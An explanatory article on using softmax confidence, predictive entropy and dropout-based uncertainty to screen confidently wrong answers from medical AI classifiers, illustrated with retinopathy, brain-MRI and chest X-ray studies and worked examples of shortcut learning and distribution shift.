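# Whether predictive entropy or confidence can flag confidently wrong outputs in AI diagnostic systems

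## How a model's confidence becomes an error screen

AI diagnostic systems take patient data, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal photograph or a set of intensive-care measurements, and return a disease, a grade or a yes-or-no answer. Many also attach a probability to each answer. A hospital can then accept the high-probability answers and send the rest to a clinician, an approach researchers call selective prediction. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

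The screen catches a wrong answer only if the model assigns that answer a low probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned of a medical model that confidently classifies cases it should flag for a human, so its wrong diagnoses go through unmarked. A wrong answer with a probability high enough to pass the screen is called a confident error, or in some papers a silent failure. The number of confident errors a hospital should expect depends on where the probability comes from.

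### From scores to probabilities

A classifier, meaning a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, first computes a raw score for each answer. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score z and dividing by the total:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax's outputs are all positive and sum to 1. With two possible answers, only the gap between their scores matters. A gap of zero gives each answer 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives the leading answer 0.9, a gap of 3.9 gives it 0.98 and a gap of 4.6 gives it 0.99. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest change in the scores can move an answer from doubtful to nearly certain. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as the reason softmax so often produces high probabilities. When they fed random noise into a network trained to read handwritten digits, it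 gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The formula doesn't account for whether the input resembles anything in the training data. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) note in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that softmax returns a set of probabilities for every scan, including one quite unlike the training images.

Confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer it chooses, usually the largest softmax output. Predictive entropy summarises the whole set of probabilities:

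H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Predictive entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. For two answers, the entropy in nats (the unit when using the natural logarithm) is 0.693 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.325 at 0.9 and 0.056 at 0.99.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it makes no difference whether a screen uses entropy or confidence. Entropy falls steadily as confidence rises from 0.5 to 1, so every entropy cutoff has exactly one matching confidence cutoff. For example, reviewing every case with an entropy above 0.325 selects the same patients as reviewing every case with a confidence below 0.9.

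Confidence and entropy can rank cases differently when there are three or more possible answers. Suppose one patient gets the probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another gets 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. The second patient's result has higher confidence but also higher entropy (0.890 against 0.673), because the remaining probability is spread over two alternatives. Reviewing the least confident results first would put the first patient ahead of the second, while reviewing the highest-entropy results first would reverse the order. The difference seems to matter little in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a score that measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread, which rises as entropy falls, and its results correlated highly with those of plain confidence.

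Entropy is common in the medical literature. Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, reviewed 22 papers and found that most evaluated their methods with either predictive entropy or predictive variance. The probabilities used to compute entropy can come from a single softmax, but some groups average them over several networks or over repeated runs with randomly dropped units. Language-model researchers also compute entropy over repeated samples of text.

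### Measuring the screen

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair: a model that answers, and a rule that decides whether to release the answer. The usual rule is a threshold on confidence. Two numbers then describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

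selective risk = wrong answers released / all answers released

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

A confidence threshold can greatly reduce errors while the model still answers most cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an image network (VGG-16) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes. It got about 6.5% of images wrong when it had to answer all of them. With a threshold set to keep errors to at most 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Their method also guarantees that the true error rate has at most a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the computed bound. But the guarantee assumes that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the labelled cases used to set the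 threshold, which a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere cannot take for granted.

A threshold suits one hospital and one workload, so researchers also want a measure that covers all thresholds. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) does this, and lower is better. Suppose a model answers ten cases, two of them wrongly, and the cases are ranked from most to least confident. If the errors are in third and tenth place, selective risk is zero for the first two cases, rises to one in three at the third, falls to one in nine at the ninth, and ends at two in ten. The AURC is the average of the ten values, 0.153. With both errors at the bottom of the ranking, it would have been 0.031, the lowest possible value for a model with this accuracy. The difference, 0.122, is the excess AURC. Nearly all of it comes from the error in third place, which stays among the released answers at almost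 every threshold.

The error-detection AUROC summarizes the same ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the ten-case example, the wrong answer has the higher score in 10 of the 16 possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.625.

All these measures depend only on the order of the cases, so performance comes down to how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness (*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, 2026). Softmax confidence can therefore be badly inflated and still useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 even though wrong answers had a mean confidence of 80%, because right answers tended to score even higher.

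A high AUROC can make a screen look better than it is when errors are rare. On handwritten digits, where the network got only 1.7% wrong, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97. But precision (the share of flagged cases that really were wrong) was only about 48% when averaged over flagging thresholds, so about half the alarms were false. In a hospital, false alarms add reading time, which AUROC alone does not show.

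Choosing a model by accuracy alone can mean picking one whose uncertainty is almost useless for screening errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared a new method with four existing ones on clinical text. The most accurate of the four existing methods was right in 76.7% of cases, but its entropy detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.584, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

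### Calibrated models make confident errors too

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies: among answers at 0.8, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance in each bin between mean confidence and the share of right answers, and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

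ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − mean confidence|

A calibrated model still makes confident errors, but at a predictable rate. Of 1,000 answers given at 0.98 confidence, about 20 are wrong. Because all 1,000 have the same confidence score, the score can't identify those 20, and the hospital must either accept the errors or review all 1,000 cases. A model that gave every answer at 0.98 and was right 98% of the time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but an error-detection AUROC of 0.5.

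Recalibration does not solve this problem. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. With a constant of 2, a two-answer confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Both values fall but their order stays the same, so the same patients are reviewed first. With more than two answers, the order can shift slightly. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three image networks on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three and left the excess AURC largely unchanged. Their networks were small and the images were not medical, but the two-answer result follows from arithmetic and holds for a model of any size.

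ECE also needs labelled cases that were not used for calibration. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, report ECE and AURC for nine networks on images of cervical cells, which is more than most work in that field reports. They caution that they had no fully independent set for calibration, so they treat the figures that depend on that step as exploratory.

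### Shortcuts

Confidence reflects whatever evidence the model learned to use. That evidence may be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives hospital-specific markers and differences in image resolution as examples. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts, lists chest drains as a proxy for a collapsed lung, and a case in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels.

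A study of knee X-rays shows how readily this happens. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, took images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and trained models to predict whether the patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the models reached surprising accuracy at a task with no medical basis. Medical Economics (2024) puts the number of X-rays at over 25,000. The networks were of a simple, standard type (ResNet18), and Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (These figures measure how well the models told the two groups of patients apart. They are not error-detection AUROCs.)

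Although a knee does not show what the patient drinks, a model can detect where the X-ray was taken. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper from the same group, reports that the same type of network identified the clinical centre behind a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed considerably between centres. A model that recognises the centre therefore has a statistical clue about the patient that does not come from the joint.

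The Dartmouth team had only marginal success in removing the influence of site and equipment, because the models picked up other patterns instead. The models could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Their saliency maps, which are meant to explain a prediction by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced it, did not reveal these patterns. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the maps as spurious.

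Health Imaging quotes the researchers as cautioning that a model's ability to learn to spot such variables does not establish that it uses them when trained for another task. An AUC of 0.73 also indicates a weak shortcut that would rarely justify a near-certain answer, and shortcuts become a problem for an error screen when they are strong.

### A marker that stops matching

A hypothetical hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a small letter in the corner of the image. In the training data, patients nearly always have the disease when the letter is present and nearly always don't when it is missing, so the letter matches the diagnosis in 98% of cases. Suppose the model learns to rely only on the letter.

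Training then pushes its confidence to a particular value. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gives probability q to whatever the marker indicates, its average loss is

−0.98 log q − 0.02 log(1 − q)

and this is smallest at q = 0.98. So the model answers every case at 0.98, with an entropy of 0.098 nats. (Real networks often overshoot and end up more confident than their accuracy warrants, which would make matters worse.) At the training hospital the model is right 98% of the time and perfectly calibrated.

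Now suppose a second hospital installs the model. This hospital uses the portable machine for all sorts of patients, so the marker matches the diagnosis in only 60% of cases. This difference between the training data and the cases encountered in use is called a distribution shift. The model still relies on the marker and still gives its answers with 0.98 confidence.

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
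| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker matches the diagnosis | 98% | 60% |
| Confidence of every answer | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Entropy of every answer | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.38 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because all 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.98, no threshold separates the 400 wrong ones from the 600 right ones. The hospital releases every answer if it sets the threshold at or below 0.98, and sends every patient to a clinician if it sets it higher. If confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the hospital could have released 600 answers without an error. If staff have time to read 300 cases, using confidence to choose them is no better than choosing at random, and they will find about 120 errors.

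In the last row of the table, the screen never worked, even at the old hospital, but with only 20 errors per 1,000, nobody had much reason to notice. Monitoring average confidence or entropy after installation would not reveal the problem, because neither has changed, so detecting it would require labelled cases from the new hospital.

With such labels, the hospital could recalibrate the model. Dividing its scores by about 9.6 would lower the confidence of every answer from 0.98 to 0.60 and return the ECE to zero. This would help, because staff would know not to trust the model, but they still could not tell which 400 answers are wrong.

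This example is extreme because the model uses only the marker. Suppose it also uses the appearance of the lungs, which points to the right diagnosis in 75% of cases at both hospitals, independently of the marker. A model that weighs the two correctly for the training hospital still follows the marker whenever they conflict, but its confidence is then 0.94, compared with 0.99 when they agree. At the new hospital, a threshold of 0.95 would send 450 of 1,000 cases to a clinician, including 300 of the 400 errors. The other 550 answers would go through, 100 of them wrong. The error-detection AUROC rises to 0.75. Confidence can therefore still flag some errors when a model uses a shortcut. How well it does so depends on how much evidence about the disease the model also uses, which has to be measured for each model.

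Rabanser and Papernot tested selective prediction on Camelyon17-WILDS, a cancer-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital system than its training images. They found that this shift widened the gap between the accuracy of the released answers and the accuracy that a perfect ordering of the answers would give. Their experiment does not establish that a shortcut caused this.

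### Uncertain errors, confident errors and right answers for the wrong reason

Arguments about whether uncertainty "works" in medical AI often merge outcomes that call for different remedies.

The screen is meant to catch answers that are both wrong and uncertain. Most reports of success are about these errors. Researchers discard the least certain cases, and accuracy on the rest goes up. The drawback is that clinicians also spend time on correct answers that were uncertain.

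Other answers are wrong but have high confidence. Kurz and colleagues describe a study of skin-lesion images that sorted predictions into four cells, according to whether they were correct or incorrect and certain or uncertain. A natural aim is to make the incorrect-and-certain cell as small as possible, and its size depends partly on the threshold. A wrong answer at 0.93 passes a threshold of 0.9 but fails one of 0.95, so a hospital that sets a stricter threshold turns some confident errors into uncertain ones. But when an error has the same score as correct answers, as in the marker example, any threshold that flags the error also flags those correct answers.

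Some answers are right for a reason unrelated to the patient, including all 980 of the model's right answers at the training hospital. The four-cell table puts them under correct and certain, its best cell, and AURC and error-detection AUROC also count them as successes. They can look better than answers based on the patient. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found low entropy in chest X-ray answers that stayed the same without the image. Such answers do no harm while the marker still matches the diagnosis, so a test at the training hospital passes them. Finding them requires changing the input, for instance by covering the marker or withholding the image, and checking whether the answer changes.

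## Referring uncertain cases in retinopathy and brain MRI

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, is one of the leading causes of blindness among working-age people in developed countries. Early detection can prevent vision loss, but grading retinal photographs takes a lot of specialist time. A model could reduce that work by handling the clear cases and referring the rest. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tried this on a large scale in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time, on photographs from a Kaggle data-science competition and tested them on 53,576 others. Clinicians had graded every photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). One network separated grade 0 from all higher grades, and a second separated mild or no disease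 from moderate or worse disease.

### A hundred predictions per photograph

The uncertainty score came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Leibig and colleagues left it on and ran each photograph through the network 100 times, which took about a fifth of a second in total. Each run switched off different units, so the predicted probability of disease varied slightly between runs. They based the diagnosis on the average of the 100 probabilities, with a cutoff of 0.5, and used the standard deviation as the uncertainty score.

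For one clearly diseased eye, every run returned a probability of 1.0, so the standard deviation was zero. A second eye had an average probability of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly classified it as healthy. A third had an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly classified it as diseased.

To simulate referral, the researchers ranked the test photographs by standard deviation, removed the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest. When they removed 20%, the network for detecting any retinopathy correctly classified at least 90% of the remaining photographs, compared with about 87% when they removed the same number at random.

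The network gets about 130 of every 1,000 photographs wrong. After it refers 200, at most 80 of the other 800 answers are wrong, so the referred group contains at least 50 errors, nearly 40% of the total. A random 200 would contain about 26, so referral catches roughly twice as many errors as chance. However, it still misses up to 80 errors, and up to 150 of the 200 referred photographs already had the right answer.

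Entropy worked about as well as the standard deviation when the researchers computed it from the averaged probabilities. Entropy from a single run with dropout off did much worse. For the network looking for any retinopathy, referring up to about 30% of photographs by single-run entropy gave a lower AUC for separating diseased from healthy eyes than referring at random. However, on a public network from one of the competition's entrants, single-run probabilities near 0.5 were a usable sign of uncertainty.

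Doctors would probably have been unsure about many of the referred photographs too. The grades on either side of the line between healthy and diseased were overrepresented among the most uncertain cases. Some patients had one eye labelled healthy and the other diseased, which leaves the patient's status unclear. At one cutoff, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from such patients, compared with about 8% of those not referred.

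### Messidor and photographs of other things

Leibig and colleagues also tested the networks on Messidor, a set of 1,200 retinal photographs that they had not used for training. For detecting any retinopathy, referring 30% of the photographs raised the AUC from 0.936 to 0.968, compared with a rise from 0.889 to 0.918 on the Kaggle photographs. But Messidor was a fairly weak test of distribution shift, because the networks performed better on it than on the Kaggle data and were less uncertain about it.

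The researchers then gave the networks 49,101 photographs of everyday objects. Average uncertainty was higher than for retinal photographs, but the values overlapped with those for the Kaggle images, so the score was a poor check on whether an image showed a retina. A separate detector did better. It learned the network's usual internal features for retinas and measured how far a new image's features departed from them.

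Some confident errors in these tests may be mistakes in the labels. Competition participants and clinicians had questioned the quality of the Kaggle data. Leibig and colleagues point out that an easy photograph with the wrong label should appear as a wrong answer with low uncertainty, but they did not establish how often this happened.

### Later tests on photographs from India

Two follow-up studies from the University of Oxford trained models on the Kaggle photographs, which came from the US screening service EyePACS, and tested them on APTOS, a collection from India. The Indian clinics had used different cameras and seen a different population. Both studies had models detect moderate or worse disease and ranked cases by predictive entropy. The studies were *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019)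 and *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022).

The table converts the reported accuracy figures for dropout models into errors per 1,000 photographs, before and after the model refers the most uncertain half. Referring a random half would catch 50% of the errors.

| Study and test images | Errors with no referral | Errors released after referring half | Share of errors caught |
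| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filos and colleagues, Kaggle | 155 | 44 | 72% |
| Filos and colleagues, APTOS | 214 | 80 | 63% |
| Band and colleagues, EyePACS | 91 | 13 | 86% |
| Band and colleagues, APTOS | 132 | 60 | 55% |

In both studies the screen caught a smaller share of errors on the Indian photographs. The drop was much larger for Band and colleagues, from six errors in seven to only slightly better than chance. Their model was also the more accurate of the two, so higher accuracy on the new images didn't mean a better screen. It isn't clear why the results differ so much. Band and colleagues used a network about ten times larger, prepared the images differently and averaged 5 runs per photograph, while Filos and colleagues averaged 100. Neither study isolates the effect of any of these differences.

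Filos and colleagues also tested the same trained networks with dropout off, using the single-run probability as the score. On the Indian photographs, referring half the cases raised accuracy only from 76.5% to 77.5%, a change within the margin of error. With dropout on, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 84.1%. This agrees with the 2017 finding that averaging over many runs gives a better ranking than a single run. Some other uncertainty methods performed better than dropout in the larger benchmark.

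A further problem in Band and colleagues' results is that referral lowered their dropout model's AUC on the Indian photographs. With no referral, the AUC was 94.0%, higher than the 91.4% on the American photographs, so a hospital that checked only this number would have thought the model suited its patients well. When the model referred the most uncertain half, AUC on the rest fell to 87.4%, and when it referred 70%, AUC fell to 65.3%. Accuracy meanwhile rose slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%. AUC probably fell because the remaining photographs all have probabilities near 0 or 1. A diseased eye with a probability near 0 then ranks below almost every healthy eye, so a modest number of confident errors can lower AUC sharply while barely changing accuracy.

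A shift in disease severity caused less trouble. Band and colleagues trained models on photographs showing at most moderate retinopathy, then tested them on 3,524 showing severe or more advanced disease. After referring about half of these, the dropout model was 100% accurate on the rest. Severe disease often looks like moderate disease with stronger signs, which probably made these cases easier to recognise. But an ordinary network and two of the other methods assigned low uncertainty to many of their wrong answers. Every eye in this test was diseased, so each of those errors was a case of advanced retinopathy that would have been missed and not referred.

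Newer work on retinal grading also tries conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible grades instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the true grade. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* notes that the guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The guarantee may therefore not hold when the system is used at a different clinic.

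### Thirty-four errors in 1,000 brain scans

Researchers have since applied the screen to models that take both images and text. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) fine-tuned one such model, the biomedical LLaVA-Med, to sort brain MRI slices into four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The model correctly classified 966 of 1,000 test slices from the public BRISC2025 collection. Confidence and entropy came from a single run. Scores of this kind take little compute, but they did badly in the retinopathy studies.

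The rule withheld an answer if its confidence was below 0.6 or its entropy was above 1.0. The entropy condition can add only a few cases. At a confidence of 0.6, entropy exceeds 1.0 only if the remaining 0.4 is spread over all three other classes. Above a confidence of about 0.67, entropy can't exceed 1.0, so the rule released every answer in that range.

The screen withheld 18 of the 1,000 answers. Alshamlan had not kept the individual predictions, so she worked out how many of the 18 were wrong from the recorded withholding rate of 1.8% and the accuracy before and after withholding, which was 96.6% and 96.0%. The 96.0% must be a share of all 1,000 slices, with withheld answers counted as not correct, which is why accuracy appears to fall. If it were a share of the 982 released answers, about 23 right answers would have to be among the 18 withheld, which is impossible. The model therefore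 gave 966 right answers and released 960 of them, so 6 of the withheld answers were right and 12 were wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Released | 22 | 960 | 982 |
| Total | 34 | 966 | 1,000 |

The screen caught 12 of 34 errors (35.3%), reducing selective risk from 34 in 1,000 (3.40%) to 22 in 982 (2.24%), a relative reduction of about a third.

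Two thirds of the flagged answers were wrong (12 of 18), but the screen missed about two thirds of all errors (22 of 34). Both are possible because there were far fewer flagged answers than errors. A radiologist who reviewed only the flagged scans would find errors in two thirds of them and might conclude that the screen was excellent, without ever seeing the other 22 errors.

The rule withheld only 18 answers, so even a perfect ranking would have caught just 18 of the 34 errors and released the other 16, for a selective risk of 1.63%. Withholding 18 answers at random would have caught fewer than one error on average. Alshamlan calculates that the rule achieved 65.5% of the possible improvement over random withholding, with a 95% interval from 41.9% to 87.8%. The ranking was therefore informative at this cutoff, and many of the errors were missed because so few answers were withheld.

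That limit doesn't apply when more cases are flagged than there are errors. Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification of dopamine transporter*, tested small convolutional networks on a nuclear brain scan that doctors use when they suspect Parkinson's disease. The networks got 10 of 490 scans wrong. When the researchers flagged 4.3% of scans, about 21, three standard scores based on the model's output probability caught between 4 and 8 of the 10 errors. A purpose-built detector caught 9. It compared two groups of networks, one trained to avoid missing disease and the other to avoid false alarms, and flagged the scans on which they disagreed. With only 10 errors, each additional error caught or missed changes the detection rate by ten percentage points.

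### What one threshold leaves open

The other 22 errors in the MRI study all had a confidence of at least 0.6, but nobody can now recover the exact values, so it is unclear whether a stricter cutoff would have caught them. Raising the cutoff a little would catch most of them with a few extra reviews if they were just above 0.6, but if most were at 0.99, catching them would mean reviewing nearly every scan.

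Alshamlan shows how wide this gap is by calculating the error-detection AUROC in the two extreme cases. It could be as high as 0.996 if the 22 errors were the least confident of the released answers, or as low as 0.351, which is worse than chance, if they were the most confident. The recorded counts are consistent with any value in between. The full risk–coverage curve would resolve the uncertainty, but calculating it requires the lost probabilities. Mean confidence was 96.4%, close to the model's accuracy, but this does not show whether the errors ranked below the correct answers in confidence.

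Because of the missing records, it is also unclear which kinds of error the rule failed to withhold. Of the 34 errors, 33 were confusions between tumour types and one was a tumour that the model labelled as no tumour. The missed tumour is arguably the most dangerous error in the set, and the records don't show whether the rule withheld it.

Alshamlan chose the cutoffs of 0.6 and 1.0 by trial during development and did not document which images she used. She may have used the test images, which would make the reduction in risk too optimistic by an unknown amount. All the test slices came from the same collection as the training slices, so the results don't show whether the screen would work at another hospital. The collection also has no patient identifiers, so several slices may show the same person, and the true uncertainty around the 35.3% could be wider than the reported interval of 21.5%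 to 52.1%. Running the model again and saving its probabilities would produce the missing curve without retraining. Alshamlan adds that a fair test of the cutoffs would need new images, because she has already examined the results on these 1,000.

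## One entropy threshold for chest X-ray questions

In the retinopathy studies, a single run of the network gave a poorer uncertainty score than the average of many runs. But a 2026 study from the University of New Haven found that one run was enough for yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The study reported that the entropy from that run flags both wrong answers and answers that change when someone rewords the question.

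The researchers tested vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text. The main one, MedGemma-4B, is a medical model from Google with about four billion parameters. The second, LLaVA-Rad-7B, is a radiology model with about seven billion. The researchers took the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its first word and converted them into probabilities, rather than using a written reply.

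The test questions ask whether a finding is present and come from two public collections. MIMIC-CXR, which holds X-rays from a Boston hospital, supplied 196 cases, and PadChest, from a hospital in Spain, supplied 861. The researchers fine-tuned MedGemma only on MIMIC-CXR, so the PadChest cases test the model under distribution shift.

The study builds on a benchmark from the same lab. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) created the benchmark by using GPT-4 to reword each question, for example from "Is there a pneumothorax?" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" A second language model discarded any rewording that could have a different answer from the original question for some X-ray. An answer counts as changed if at least one rewording gets the opposite reply.

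### Why one score can track both problems

The argument depends on the margin, which is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The answer is "Yes" if the margin is positive and "No" if it is negative. Entropy falls as the margin moves away from zero in either direction.

Rewording a question shifts the margin a little, and the answer changes only if the margin crosses zero. The closer the margin is to zero, the smaller the shift needed. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports an average shift on MIMIC-CXR questions of 1.63 for the original MedGemma-4B and 0.33 after fine-tuning. If the shifts followed a normal distribution centred on zero, one rewording would change an answer given at 0.62 confidence about 40% of the time in the original model and 12% of the time in the fine-tuned one. At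 0.9 confidence, the figures would be 14% and practically zero.

Wrong answers also tend to have margins near zero, but for a different reason. A calibrated model is wrong 38% of the time at a confidence of 0.62 and 10% of the time at 0.9. Small margins therefore indicate errors only if the model's confidence is informative about the disease. A model that has learned a strong shortcut can be wrong with a large margin, and rewording the question won't necessarily change its answer. So the argument is stronger for changed answers than for wrong ones.

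There are exceptions even among changed answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan give an example from the original MedGemma-4B. Asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung), the model answered yes with a margin of 8.75 (0.9998 confidence). Asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray, it answered no with a margin of −0.625 (0.65 confidence). On the bell curve above, a change like this would happen about once in 100,000 rewordings. An entropy screen would release the first answer and could well flag the second, so whether a doctor reviewed this patient could depend on how the question was worded. The researchers picked this case from a set of known changes, so it does not show how common such jumps are.

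### The results

Entropy predicted which answers would change with an AUROC of 0.823 on PadChest and 0.821 on MIMIC-CXR. These AUROCs measure how well entropy separates changed answers from stable ones, not how well it detects errors. The result was similar for LLaVA-Rad, at 0.83, and across five versions of MedGemma fine-tuned from different random starting points. It also held when the researchers left out rewordings involving negation.

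When the model answered only the 80% of cases with the lowest entropy, 3.3% of its answers were wrong and 5.7% changed when the question was reworded. These figures look like they come from PadChest, where 80% coverage means 689 answers and 23 errors would give 3.3%. On MIMIC-CXR, 80% coverage means about 157 answers, and no whole number of errors gives 3.3%, since five would give 3.2% and six would give 3.8%.

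The researchers also mention a model that is 91% accurate and changes 13% of its answers. If those are the overall PadChest figures, as they probably are, the model got about 77 of the 861 questions wrong. In that case, the screen caught about 54 of those errors by referring 172 cases, compared with about 15 if it had referred the same number at random. About 118 of the referred answers were correct.

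A hospital could instead set the error rate it will accept. With a target of 5%, the model answered 88.5% of the cases, or about 762 on PadChest. Up to 38 of those answers would be wrong. The researchers report that a threshold chosen on one part of the data also worked on a held-out part. A new hospital would still need its own labelled cases to choose a threshold, as an earlier version of the paper recommends.

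### Which MedGemma this was

The headline figures are labelled MedGemma-4B, but they almost certainly don't describe the model Google released. The paper's earlier version attributes its main results to a fine-tuned model called Targeted LoRA, and the current version still compares a single model with an ensemble of adapters, the small add-ons that this kind of fine-tuning produces.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained 4.38 million extra weights, about 0.1% of the model, in five of its 34 layers. One part of the training loss penalised the model for giving different probabilities to a question and its rewording, and the other penalised wrong answers. The second part was necessary because, when they trained for consistency alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which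 made its answers perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance.

Fine-tuning with both parts reduced the share of changed answers from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 MIMIC-CXR questions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference within the margin of error. On 250 PadChest questions, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

Fine-tuning also seems to matter a great deal for the entropy screen. In the earlier version of the entropy study, the original MedGemma's entropy predicted changed answers with an AUROC of only 0.593 on PadChest and 0.518 on MIMIC-CXR, close to chance. A hospital that applied an entropy threshold to MedGemma-4B without fine-tuning the model shouldn't expect the study's main results.

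### The revised figures

The earlier version of the study described a much weaker screen. Both versions used 861 PadChest cases.

| Fine-tuned MedGemma-4B | Earlier version | Current version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for predicting changed answers, PadChest | 0.711 | 0.823 |
| Wrong answers at 80% coverage | 21.6% | 3.3% |
| Changed answers at 80% coverage | 35.1% | 5.7% |
| Coverage at a 5% error target, single run | 7.3% | 88.5% |
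| Coverage at a 5% error target, dropout | 21.5% | about the same as a single run |

Most of the improvement in coverage probably comes from a more accurate model rather than a better ranking. The earlier model got 28.3% of PadChest questions wrong, so it had to withhold nearly all its answers to reach a 5% error rate, while a model that starts at about 9% has far fewer errors to remove.

The current abstract does not explain the change. The lab's notes on a separate test of commercial models may offer a clue, since they record two corrections to the lab's code (SAIL Lab, 2026). The new code loads 16-bit images safely and uses the real reference answers, whereas earlier scripts had set them all to "yes".

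An image-loading fault that affected only PadChest would fit the pattern. The AUROC for changed answers rose by 0.112 on PadChest but by 0.014 on MIMIC-CXR, where the number of test cases also doubled from 98 to 196. The fault in the reference answers fits less well. In the earlier version, the original LLaVA-Rad answered yes to 99.3% of PadChest questions, so it would have scored 99.3% if every reference answer had been yes, but it scored 82.7%.

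The earlier results also look doubtful when compared with *PSF-Med*. In the earlier results, the original MedGemma changed its answer on 81.7% of PadChest questions. In *PSF-Med*, the same model changed its answer for 13.1% of PadChest rewordings, with about four rewordings per question. Even if every change had occurred on a different question, only about 52% of questions would have been affected. The two papers used different selections of questions, so the discrepancy doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to prefer the current figures and to want another group to reproduce them.

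### Dropout and the ensemble

The current version reports no practical benefit on PadChest from the methods that require more computation. Averaging several runs with dropout on gave about the same coverage at the 5% target as a single run. Averaging five separately fine-tuned adapters lowered the error-detection AUROC by 0.111 compared with using one.

This doesn't contradict the retinopathy results, because the dropout here was very mild. In the earlier version, it switched off 5% of units, only inside the adapter, which left nearly all of the model untouched. Disagreement between the ten runs contributed only 0.0002 of the 0.539 nats of total entropy, and raising the rate to 20% hardly changed this. Dropout throughout the model might give a different result.

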